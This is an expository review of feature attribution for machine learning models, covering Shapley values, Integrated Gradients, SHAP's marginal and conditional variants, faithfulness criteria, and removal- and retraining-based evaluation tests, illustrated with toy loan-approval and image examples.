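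Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy completeness, strong linearity, symmetry and a fourth rule, that a feature which never changes v gets zero. People often cite this theorem in favour of SHAP. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object that the linearity rule suits models that add up separate effects but has little meaning for others. They show that when a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever the feature's value. For example, if the two features are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 1/2.

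The original claims that Integrated Gradients is unique also met with counterexamples from other researchers, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. The paper supplies four replacement theorems, each proving that the method is the only one in a certain class to satisfy a certain set of rules. Such a theorem is a good reason to use the method only if the rules suit the user's question.

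Both methods also satisfy implementation invariance, which means that two models that compute the same function get the same scores. This is reasonable if the scores are used to describe a model's behaviour, but it means they can't show how the model computes its outputs. The bank model that calculates an income shortfall and the one that has memorised postcode figures would get identical attributions.

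### What the baseline changes

Suppose the loan applicant wants to know why she did better than a colleague who has the same good income but high debt. The colleague becomes the baseline. The AND model refuses the colleague, so the difference in output is still 1. Income gets 0 because it is the same for both people, and debt gets 1. The OR model approves the colleague as well, so the difference is 0 and both features get 0. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on these scores, which now differ between the two models. Sarpong and Commey use the same arithmetic for AND to argue that the old and new scores are both valid because they are based on different comparisons.

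A baseline can also be a whole population. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common and the calculation averages over all of them, each feature's Shapley value for this applicant is 3/8 under AND and 1/8 under OR. The two values add up to 3/4 under AND and 1/4 under OR, because the AND model approves a quarter of applicants and the OR model approves three quarters. The scores therefore partly reflect how unusual an approval is. If 90% of applicants had both features, the AND scores would add up to only 0.1, even though the model would still reject this applicant if either feature were missing.

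It is harder to say what an absent feature would look like in a photograph. Many programs use a black image as the baseline. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between each pixel and its baseline, so a black pixel then always scores zero, even if the network has recognised a black cat by its fur. Sarpong and Commey cite a finding from *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that switching from a black baseline to an average one can reverse the sign of most scores. They consider a black baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred copy or an average image. A blurred copy is also biased, because blurring hardly changes a smooth patch of sky, which can therefore get little credit.

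Even with a sensible baseline, a positive score does not mean that increasing the feature would raise the output. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with the formula f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 across the population. For a person with x = 1, the model outputs 2, compared with an average output of 0, so x gets a score of +2. But 2 is the model's maximum output, so raising x would lower the output.

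### Breaking or keeping correlations

SHAP usually fills in absent features from real data and averages the model's outputs. Suppose it needs v for a set in which low debt is present and income is absent. It could draw incomes from all past applicants, which breaks any correlation between income and debt, or only from applicants with low debt, which keeps it. Researchers call the first version marginal or interventional, and the second conditional or observational:

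- Marginal: v(S) = average of f with the features in S fixed and the rest drawn from everyone
- Conditional: v(S) = average of f among people who match the applicant on the features in S

The two versions agree if the features are independent. If they are correlated, the conditional version can give credit to a feature the model never uses. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a very simple case, which translates easily into loans. A third model approves everyone with a good income and ignores debt. In its data, half the applicants have both features and the other half have neither. For an applicant with both, the values are:

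| Features present | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Good income | 1 | 1 |
| Low debt | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal version, v stays at 1/2 when debt joins first and at 1 when it joins second, so debt's Shapley value is 0 and income gets the full 1/2. In the conditional version, debt raises v from 1/2 to 1 when it joins first, because anyone with low debt also has a good income, and adds nothing when it joins second. Its Shapley value is therefore (1/2 + 0)/2 = 1/4, the same as income's, although the model does not use debt.

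This is consistent with Shapley's rule that a feature which changes nothing gets zero because, as Janzing and colleagues explain, the rule applies to v, and debt does change the conditional v. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, point to the same problem and argue that the choice of v makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless in practice. The theorem selects one answer for each v, and different choices of v give very different answers.

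Janzing and colleagues recommend the marginal version. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. Setting one input directly leaves the others unchanged, even if they are correlated in the outside world, so breaking the correlations is the right way to study the model. They also tested both versions on linear models and found much smaller errors with the marginal one. However, they defined a feature's correct score as its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is what the marginal version computes for a linear model. The test therefore couldn't have favoured the conditional version, though it does show how much the two can differ.

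Breaking correlations also creates a serious problem, because the scores then depend on how the model handles out-of-distribution inputs. If everyone in the data has both a low income and high debt or neither, the marginal version still runs the model on people with a good income and high debt, a combination that never occurs in the data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* objects to the standard version of SHAP for this reason and favours keeping the correlations.

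Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. The conditional version avoids impossible applicants, but someone has to model how all the features depend on one another. Its scores also depend on which columns are in the explanation. In the AND model, with the four kinds of applicant equally common, income and debt each get 3/8. Suppose we add a column for "low debt last month", which always matches the debt column and which the model doesn't use. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, income rises to 5/12 and each debt column gets 1/6, or 1/3 between them, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed. If one column recorded a protected characteristic and another was a perfect stand-in for it, two auditors could reach different figures for the same model by listing different columns.

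Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that both versions are useful for different purposes, because the marginal version is true to the model and the conditional version is true to the data. In one demonstration, they trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using health records from 25,535 people. The conditional version gave credit to body mass index, which they had left out of the model, because it correlates with the features the model uses. They consider this useful because it could reveal a model that relies on stand-ins for a characteristic its developers deliberately excluded.

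Chen and colleagues then compared the two versions on a model they trained to predict loan default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more. As they partly acknowledge, this result is close to guaranteed, because for a linear model the marginal version ranks features by how much setting each one to its average would change the prediction. The result supports using the marginal version when an applicant wants to know about the bank's model, but an applicant cannot usually set her age or credit history to the average.

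To argue for the conditional version, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group missed some of the 40. The conditional version recovered more of them by spreading credit across each group. But the marginal version also recovered more when the researchers switched to a type of model that spreads weight across correlated genes. Someone interested in the genes may therefore do as well by changing the model. Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal version for most uses of explainable AI, where the aim is to explain the model itself.

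Much of the continuing disagreement now concerns the value function v. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that even exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and non-zero for an irrelevant one. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* attributes such results entirely to the value functions used in earlier work, and sets out properties that a better one should have. *Null importance* (2026) argues that the meaning of a zero score also depends entirely on v. It adds that a feature may contribute nothing once all the others are available and still get a non-zero Shapley value because it contributes to smaller sets. In the OR model, for example, income has a removal score of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/2.

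Switching to a different version of SHAP doesn't fix every problem with correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) simulated two correlated features with slightly different effects and found that their ranking flipped 48% of the time with one setting of the SHAP software and 34% with another. The second setting only approximates the theoretical version it is named after, so the result applies more to the software than to the theory.

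A third approach uses knowledge of how the features affect one another. If a higher income allows people to pay off their debts, some of the credit given to low debt arguably belongs to income. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) calculates a feature's total effect on this basis and splits it into a direct effect and an effect through other features. The user has to supply the causal knowledge, because it can't be derived from the model or from correlations between features.

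The ordinary versions do not provide it either. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues caution in SHAP's own documentation against using SHAP values to decide what to change in the world.

Ease of understanding is a poor guide to which version to use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several versions with the help of analysts, and the one they rated clearest samples each absent feature separately. This breaks even the correlations among the absent features and produces more impossible inputs than the ordinary marginal version does.

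## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can be clear or convincing without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg were writing about natural language processing (NLP), where researchers had no consistent definition of faithfulness and tended to invent their own tests for it. They leave to future work exactly what a model's reasoning process is and how to compare two such processes, but they are more definite about what faithfulness is not.

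### Plausibility

Some systems include a separate network that is trained to imitate explanations written by people and then writes one for each of the model's predictions. Its explanations will tend to be plausible, but the training does not require them to match how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They argue that if the judge takes the explanation as a true account of the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

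They therefore advise researchers not to use human judgement to test faithfulness. A person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. (This holds for models that nobody can read, but anyone can check an explanation of a bank's one-line formula.) Comparing the explanation with one that a person wrote in advance does not help either, because people describe how the task should be done. A faithful explanation of a model's mistake would then look wrong.

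An explanation can also improve people's work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the explanations more convincing when the model was right, so their results would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with what the model relied on.

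Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether faithful explanations also tend to match human ones. They gave the model only the 20% of words that an explanation ranked highest and recorded how much of its original score those words preserved. They repeated this with 50 random selections of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random selections that it beats. In their worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive, and gives an empty text 0.50. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" the score is 0.72, so these two words preserve 0.22 of the 0.28 difference, or 79%. If 46 of the 50 random selections preserve less, the win rate is 92%.

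For the comparison with people, Basu and Chakraborty used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators marked the words that show whether one sentence follows from the other. They tested three language models with two attribution methods each. The correlation between the win rate and the overlap with the annotators' marked words ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Each correlation is based on 351 to 493 examples, enough to rule out anything but a weak correlation.

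A noisy measure can also push a correlation towards zero. The human rationales are probably not the source of the noise, since *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets with human rationales, reports substantial agreement between the e-SNLI annotators. The win rates are more doubtful, because for another model on the same dataset, the win rate was 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the unselected words and 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other examples. The correlations also cover only one task and models with at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They are a good reason not to substitute agreement with people for this test, but weak evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are unrelated in general.

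### Accuracy and truth about the world

Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, so it does not depend on whether the model is right. If a bank's model refuses a loan to somebody who would have repaid it, a faithful explanation describes how the model reached that wrong decision.

Scientists often train a model to predict something, such as a disease, and then explain the model, hoping to learn about the disease. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this inference from the explanation to the disease fails even if the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation perfectly faithful. Researchers test reliability by comparing the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison checks the explanation against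 how the disease works.

One of Oh and Jin's cases comes from DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Heat maps indicated that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left or right side of the image. The maps were correct, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers predicted the diagnosis only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and at new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. But a heat map highlights a marker just as it highlights a diseased lung, so a reader has to know something about X-rays to recognize that the marker is a bad reason for a diagnosis.

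Testing at more hospitals reveals a spurious cue only if the cue fails at one of them. If staff everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones, a network could rely on posture instead of signs of the disease and still pass every test on ordinary patients. A sick patient in a healthy patient's posture would show which of the two the network uses, but there are no such patients in this scenario. Someone would have to create the case, for example by adding signs of the disease to an image of a healthy patient without changing the posture, and would already need to know which signs belong to the disease.

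Oh and Jin then remove the spurious cue. Two models could be right about every patient, one by steps that match the real causes of the disease and the other by different steps. Faithful explanations of the two models would describe different steps, and the tests of reliability or faithfulness would not show which description was true of the disease. A scientist could allow only models whose structure matches the known causes, but then that knowledge would come from the scientist, not the model.

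They still think explanations are useful as a source of hypotheses, provided that independent theory or experiments support them. They also accept that someone who only wants good predictions can ignore the problem. Their argument is about what would justify a belief, so it doesn't establish how often accurate models happen to share the structure of what they predict.

### Behaviour and mechanism

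In the X-ray case, changing a marker changed the output, which shows that the heat map was faithful to the network's behaviour. An explanation can also aim to meet the stricter requirement of being faithful to the mechanism. The mechanism is the steps by which the model computes its output.

Two programs can give every applicant the same score by different steps. For example, one might calculate the score from four yes/no features using a formula, while the other looks it up in a table with a row for each of the 16 possible applications. An explanation method that sees only inputs and outputs gets the same data from both programs, even if it tests all 16 applications, so it has to return the same explanation for both. (If the method makes random choices, any given explanation is as likely for one program as for the other.) But an explanation that correctly describes one program's steps is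 false of the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They set out the assumption for others to debate and did not defend it. The lookup table is a counterexample, because it gives the same outputs as the program that uses a formula but reaches them differently. Under the assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models with the same outputs. But a method that reported a formula for one program and a table for the other would be right both times. Requiring the same explanation for both programs is reasonable when explaining their behaviour, but not when explaining their mechanisms.

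One common assumption is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs if its outputs are similar, so the explanations should be similar too. Researchers can use this assumption to catch an erratic method, but a stable method isn't necessarily faithful. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the most stable explanation is one that never changes, whatever the input.

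Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define faithfulness to a model's mechanism. They treat an explanation as an algorithm and compare its intermediate values with the model's activations, layer by layer. The more closely these match over a stated range of inputs, the more faithful the explanation is. If only the final outputs match, they call the explanation behaviourally faithful. They rely on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it and the physical implementation. The two loan programs have the same goal but use different algorithms. Running one program on two kinds of chip changes only the implementation.

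This definition assumes that a network contains an algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that a model may sometimes have memorised answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb instead. The definition also can't be used to score a feature attribution, because an attribution such as "income: 1/2" doesn't describe any steps. The usual tests of attributions and rationales therefore test behaviour, and Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that theirs do too.

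### Three formulas

Jacovi and Goldberg would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs, than treat faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can nearly always find an input on which it goes wrong. Several formulas measure the degree of faithfulness. In each, s(x) is the model's score for the answer it gave on the original input x. When the input is altered, the formula still uses the score for that answer, even if the model would now give a different one.

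DeYoung and colleagues define two measures for rationales:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(the rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without the rationale)

Sufficiency measures how much the model's score for its answer falls when everything except the rationale is removed. Low sufficiency is good, because the score hardly falls if the rationale contains enough to support the answer. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score falls when only the rationale is removed, and a high value is good because the score falls sharply if the answer depended on the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues keep both measures separate from agreement with human rationales, and call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

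Yeh and colleagues define a measure for attributions, in which a low score is good:

infidelity = average over changes I of [I·φ − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here φ is the list of attributions, and I is the list of amounts to subtract from each feature. I·φ is the sum of each amount times its feature's attribution, which is the fall in the score that the attributions predict. The formula subtracts the actual fall from the predicted one and squares the difference.

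Anyone using this formula has to choose which changes to average over, and that choice can determine the result. For example, the AND model approves only applicants with both a good income and low debt. For an applicant with both, the removal scores are 1 and 1, and the Shapley values are 1/2 and 1/2. The output falls by 1 whether the applicant loses one feature or both.

| Changes | Infidelity of removal scores | Infidelity of Shapley values |
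|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature at a time | (1 − 1)² = 0 | (1/2 − 1)² = 1/4 |
| Remove both together | (2 − 1)² = 1 | (1 − 1)² = 0 |

Yeh and colleagues prove general versions of this result. Removal scores have the lowest possible infidelity when the changes remove single features. The gradient does when the changes are tiny shifts in single features, and the Shapley values do for a certain random mixture of groups of features. A researcher's choice of changes may therefore determine which attribution method ranks best by infidelity.

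### Two measures, two winners

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also disagree about which of two rationales is better. Suppose that a bank's model uses good income (a), a guarantor (b), low debt (c) and a clean payment record (d):

score = ½(a OR b) + ½(c AND d)

An applicant with all four features scores 1. One explanation of this score includes only her good income, and another includes only her low debt.

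| Rationale | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good income | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Low debt | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Good income is the better explanation by sufficiency, and low debt is the better one by comprehensiveness. Both measurements are correct. Income alone would give the applicant half the score, but removing it would not change her score because she has a guarantor. Low debt alone would give her none of the score, but removing it would reduce her score by half.

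A rationale that named all four features would score perfectly on both measures, with a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 1, but it would not show which features mattered. The measures are therefore fair only for comparing rationales of similar length. When a method ranks all the words in a text, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over several lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

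Infidelity can disagree with both of the other measures. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a four-feature model and three attributions for one of its outputs. Each attribution ranks first on a different one of the three measures. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the disagreement does not depend on erratic model behavior.

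### What a criterion consists of

Shanklin and colleagues take such criteria apart into three components. The comparisons are the altered inputs on which somebody runs the model. The assessment rule states which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Four of these are:

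| Criterion | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score should stay high | None needed, as there is one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score should fall | None needed, as there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | A chosen range of changes to the input | The attributions should predict the fall in the score | Average of the squared errors |
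| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features, all of one size, set to a baseline | Larger falls should go with larger total attributions | Correlation |

The measures in the last two rows, infidelity and correlation, test different claims. Doubling every attribution can make an explanation's infidelity score much worse but doesn't change its correlation, because correlation depends only on whether two quantities rise and fall together. Infidelity is suitable if readers will treat the attributions as amounts, and correlation is suitable if they will only compare the attributions with one another.

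### One requirement or several

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single relation that nobody has fully specified. All eight criteria test whether a claim about the model's behaviour is correct, but they test different claims. For example, a rationale that names an applicant's income could mean that she needed that income to get the loan, or that the income was enough to get it.

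Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". They studied systems in which one network selects words as a rationale and passes them to a second network, which makes the prediction. Researchers usually accept the selected words as faithful because the second network provably saw nothing else. But the first network may have learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews. Given a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short, it would then settle on a negative answer and pass on only the word "disappointed". The second network would rely on "disappointed", but the system as a whole would not, since changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the prediction. The selected word is therefore a faithful explanation only if readers take it to describe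 the second network rather than the whole system.

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to decide in advance what the highlighted words are meant to show. Their alternative system predicts from the full text, then highlights some words and checks that the model gives the same answer from those words alone. Those words can then count as evidence for the answer, but not as everything that influenced it.

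Other researchers have drawn harsher conclusions from the disagreement between criteria. Shanklin and colleagues discuss some of this work. Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychology to measures of fidelity for image heat maps, and found that the measures do not capture the same notion of fidelity. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues judged some measures too unreliable to use in practice. Azzolin and colleagues questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for networks that process graphs.

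Shanklin and colleagues can accept that the criteria measure different quantities, since sufficiency concerns what is enough and comprehensiveness concerns what is needed. The dispute is over whether there is any reason to choose between them. A developer can simply report both under separate names if they are different properties, but if they are versions of one requirement, the purpose of the explanation can favour one of them. For example, an applicant who wants to know which loss would hurt her score should be told about her low debt, which comprehensiveness identifies, even though "good income" has the better sufficiency score.

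Calling a test unreliable is different from saying it uses the wrong criterion, because a test can use the right criterion and still measure it badly. Removing features from an input also causes problems of its own. The two criticisms are hard to separate when deciding what should replace a removed feature. In Basu and Chakraborty's test, changing the replacement lowered one win rate from 86.4% to 42.6%. If the replacement is part of the claim being tested, both figures can be right, because they measure different things. If it is only a means of measuring one fixed quantity, at least one figure is badly wrong. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which view is correct and suggest that the answer may depend on the setting and the method.

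Their case for a single relation also depends partly on how they set up the problem. Their framework admits only criteria that judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original input and on altered ones, so it is unsurprising that these criteria share a standard. The formula and the lookup table would get the same marks on all of them. Someone who thinks an explanation must match the model's internal steps disagrees about which facts count, and no choice of inputs to compare will resolve that. Shanklin and colleagues recognise this as a possible rival conception, and limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

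Within those limits, their view is more useful than giving up on the measures. The question of which of two attributions is correct can have a definite answer once someone has said what the attributions are meant to show, as it does for the applicant who needed her low debt but not her income. Sarpong and Commey consider the question usually ill-posed because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers, which is fair when nobody has said what the attributions are meant to show.

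The same openness lets developers choose a criterion after seeing which one makes their explanations look best. Shanklin and colleagues ask developers to report and justify their comparisons, assessment rule and aggregation rule. When the researchers tried this on the notices that US lenders must send to refused applicants, the purpose of the notices supported some of the choices but did not settle others.

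## How faithfulness is tested when the right answer is unknown

People who need an explanation of a neural network have no known correct explanation to compare it with. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) calls this a paradox. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. They remove the features an explanation ranks highest, scramble the network's weights, or change the input slightly, and check whether the result is what they would expect if the explanation were faithful.

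### Removing the top-ranked features

A deletion test removes features a few at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's score for its original answer after each step. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 0.9 for "dog", and the score drops to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 as the test removes the top-ranked pixels. The average of the four scores is 0.4. Removing pixels in random order might give scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, with an average of 0.75. A low average is a good result for the ranking, because it means the top-ranked pixels mattered most. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the top-ranked pixels first, so a high average is good. The deletion and insertion tests apply the ideas behind comprehensiveness and sufficiency step by step.

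The random ranking is an important control because well-known methods do not always beat it. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), which proposes a rival method, compared several methods by replacing removed features with random numbers. On the insertion test, SHAP and MAPLE scored worse on average than random rankings.

Deletion and insertion tests can also contradict each other. *EvalAttAI* (2023) reports that explanations that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and suggests that the two tests may not measure the same thing. Some disagreement between them is legitimate, as it is between comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

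### Damage or lost information

The main objection to these tests is that a photograph with half its pixels missing is unlike the images the network was trained on. The score may fall because the network has lost information it relied on, or because it responds erratically to unfamiliar images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They used a network that named the right object 76.68% of the time on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was therefore still there, and the first network had failed largely because the altered images were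 unfamiliar to it.

Replacement pixels can even add evidence. *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that distinguishes black cats from white ones. Painting the important pixels black may increase the network's confidence that the cat is black.

Basu and Chakraborty partly address this problem by comparing each explanation with random selections of the same size. Both involve the same kind of damage, so any effect they share cancels out. The comparison also shows when an explanation is worse than random, which a fall in the score alone would not show.

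But the damage depends on which pixels are missing as well as how many. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed pixels from photographs of birds, either scattered at random or in a single random rectangle, and then trained networks on the damaged photographs. With half of each image gone, the networks were 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed a rectangle. With 90% gone, the figures were 62% and 5%. Neither method used any information about a network to choose the pixels, so an explanation that highlights a solid patch could score better than scattered random pixels just because of its shape. A fairer control would use random patches of a similar shape.

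### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues developed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They used an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaced a share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. A method scored higher the more accuracy fell. They tested 18 methods and variants on three photo datasets at five levels of removal, training five networks for each combination.

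Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking on every collection and at every level. (Guided Backpropagation calculates gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network.) SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

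There are good reasons to doubt that ROAR measures faithfulness, and these results count heavily against Integrated Gradients only if it does. As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one the method explained. Suppose a bank's network relies on income and ignores a column of tax payments that would predict repayment equally well. An explanation that names income is correct. But when researchers remove income and retrain, the new network uses the tax payments instead, so accuracy barely falls and the correct explanation scores poorly.

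The ROAR paper's own demonstration on artificial data shows the same gap between what the data contain and what the model uses. It used 16 features, only four of which carried any signal about the answer, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the 12 were removed, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, as in ROAR, accuracy held until the informative features began to go. But all 16 features were generated with a shared source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 to subtract that noise from the four. The original model probably did rely on them. If so, the test without retraining correctly showed that the model used the 12, while ROAR correctly showed that they carried no signal about the answer.

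Cai and colleagues found another fault in how ROAR treats negative attributions. Suppose a network treats pointed ears as evidence for "fox" and against "cat", although cats have them too. ROAR removes the ears from photographs of foxes, where they get positive scores, but leaves them in photographs of cats, where they get negative scores. Only the cats now have pointed ears, so a new network can use the ears to identify cats. Accuracy stays high, and ROAR penalises an explanation that was right about the ears. The original experiments fit this account. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores from the three basic methods, which removes the minus signs, all three went from worse than random to slightly better than random.

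As a remedy, Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features and removing the rest. They also retrain only the network's final layer, so most of the original network stays unchanged. Integrated Gradients now came first on all three small image collections. On ImageNet, it again did well with one kind of network, but it was almost indistinguishable from random with another, a transformer called SwinT.

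One suggestion is that effects may cancel along the straight path from the baseline to the input. In the formula (x₁ − x₂)², for example, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0, the two features are equal at every point on the path. The slope is therefore always zero and both features get an attribution of 0, even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points on the path improved the results on SwinT.

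Cai and colleagues had expected, on theoretical grounds, that Integrated Gradients would do best, and they treated its success as a sign that their test worked. This reasoning is circular if the same result is also used as evidence for Integrated Gradients. Its failure on SwinT is more informative because they didn't expect it. The test may also distinguish between methods less well than their results suggest, because when Hooker and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels and retrained fully, all the methods scored within a narrow range.

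Good ROAR scores are doubtful too. Song and colleagues blurred heat maps before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring uses no information about the network, and they prove that it cannot make a map more informative about the network. Yet it improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant designed to stop the shape of the removed area from revealing the answer. They attribute this to a bias towards blurry maps, which select solid areas for removal. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more scattered pixels, so the shape of the removed area may explain part of those two methods' success.

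The shape of the removed area can also shift the result in the opposite direction. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network new cues. For instance, a dog-shaped hole could reveal that the photograph showed a dog.

### Better replacements

Other researchers keep the original network and look for a better way to replace the missing features. Madsen and colleagues avoided the problem by training language models on masked text from the start, but this does not help with a model that is already trained.

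FUD, a test by Zhu and colleagues, keeps the pixels an explanation ranks highest and fills in the rest of the image with a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually turning noise into an image. An ordinary diffusion model might restore the missing evidence, for example by drawing a cat around a cat's ears. So in the last 5% of the steps, FUD steers the filling away from anything that would raise the network's score for its original answer. If the kept pixels are the important ones, the network's confidence in that answer should stay high.

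Zhu and colleagues used an automatic detector to check whether the images were realistic. A score of 0.5 means the detector is guessing, and 1 means it always recognises an altered image. For one network, it scored 0.90 on images from the usual deletion and insertion tests and 0.69 on those from FUD. FUD's filled images are harder to detect, but they still clearly differ from ordinary photographs.

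The network's confidence also fell more steadily as FUD kept fewer pixels. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady fall, Integrated Gradients scored 0.22 under the usual test and 0.69 under FUD. But this does not show that FUD ranks explanations correctly, because confidence might fall steadily even for a poor explanation. The more of the image FUD fills in, the more it can steer the network away from the original answer. Testing a random ranking would help to settle this, but the 11 methods compared did not include one. FUD is also slow, since each filling takes a few seconds per image.

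Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, replace features with adversarial values. They make a copy of the input in which tiny changes to every feature push the network towards a mistake. They then put the changed values into only the features that the explanation ranks highest, and separately into only those it ranks lowest. If the ranking is faithful, changing the top-ranked features should do more harm. With a random ranking, both changes should do equal harm on average, so any consistent difference must come from the replacement rather than the explanation.

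AIM was generally less biased on this check than setting features to zero or filling them in from their neighbours. Hsieh and colleagues compared the three replacements on images, sound recordings and recordings of brain activity, in six settings that defined the features differently. In all six, the explanation method that scored as most faithful under AIM was not the one that scored best under either of the other replacements. A developer could therefore change which method scores best by changing only the replacement.

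In 30 of 48 combinations of data, network and feature type, AIM also gave the most consistent ranking of methods, whether the top-ranked or the bottom-ranked features were changed first. Hsieh and colleagues caution that consistency does not rule out bias. Because AIM makes such small changes, it tests sensitivity to a feature rather than the effect of removing it. It may therefore miss a saturated feature, as a gradient does.

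Some tests on text keep more of a word the higher its attribution score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that methods with higher average scores can then keep more words, which inflates their results. Suppose one method gives two words scores of 0.8 and 0.4, another gives them 0.4 and 0.2, and the test uses these scores as the chances of keeping each word. Both methods rank the words identically, but the first keeps twice as many on average. The paper therefore compares methods only when they keep the same expected share of the text. This makes the comparison fairer, but the shortened text may still be unlike anything the model has seen.

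### Scrambling the weights

A heat map can look sensible even if it has little to do with the network. An edge detector, for example, outlines the objects in a photograph without using a network, and a person might mistake the outline of a bird for evidence that the network had recognised the bird.

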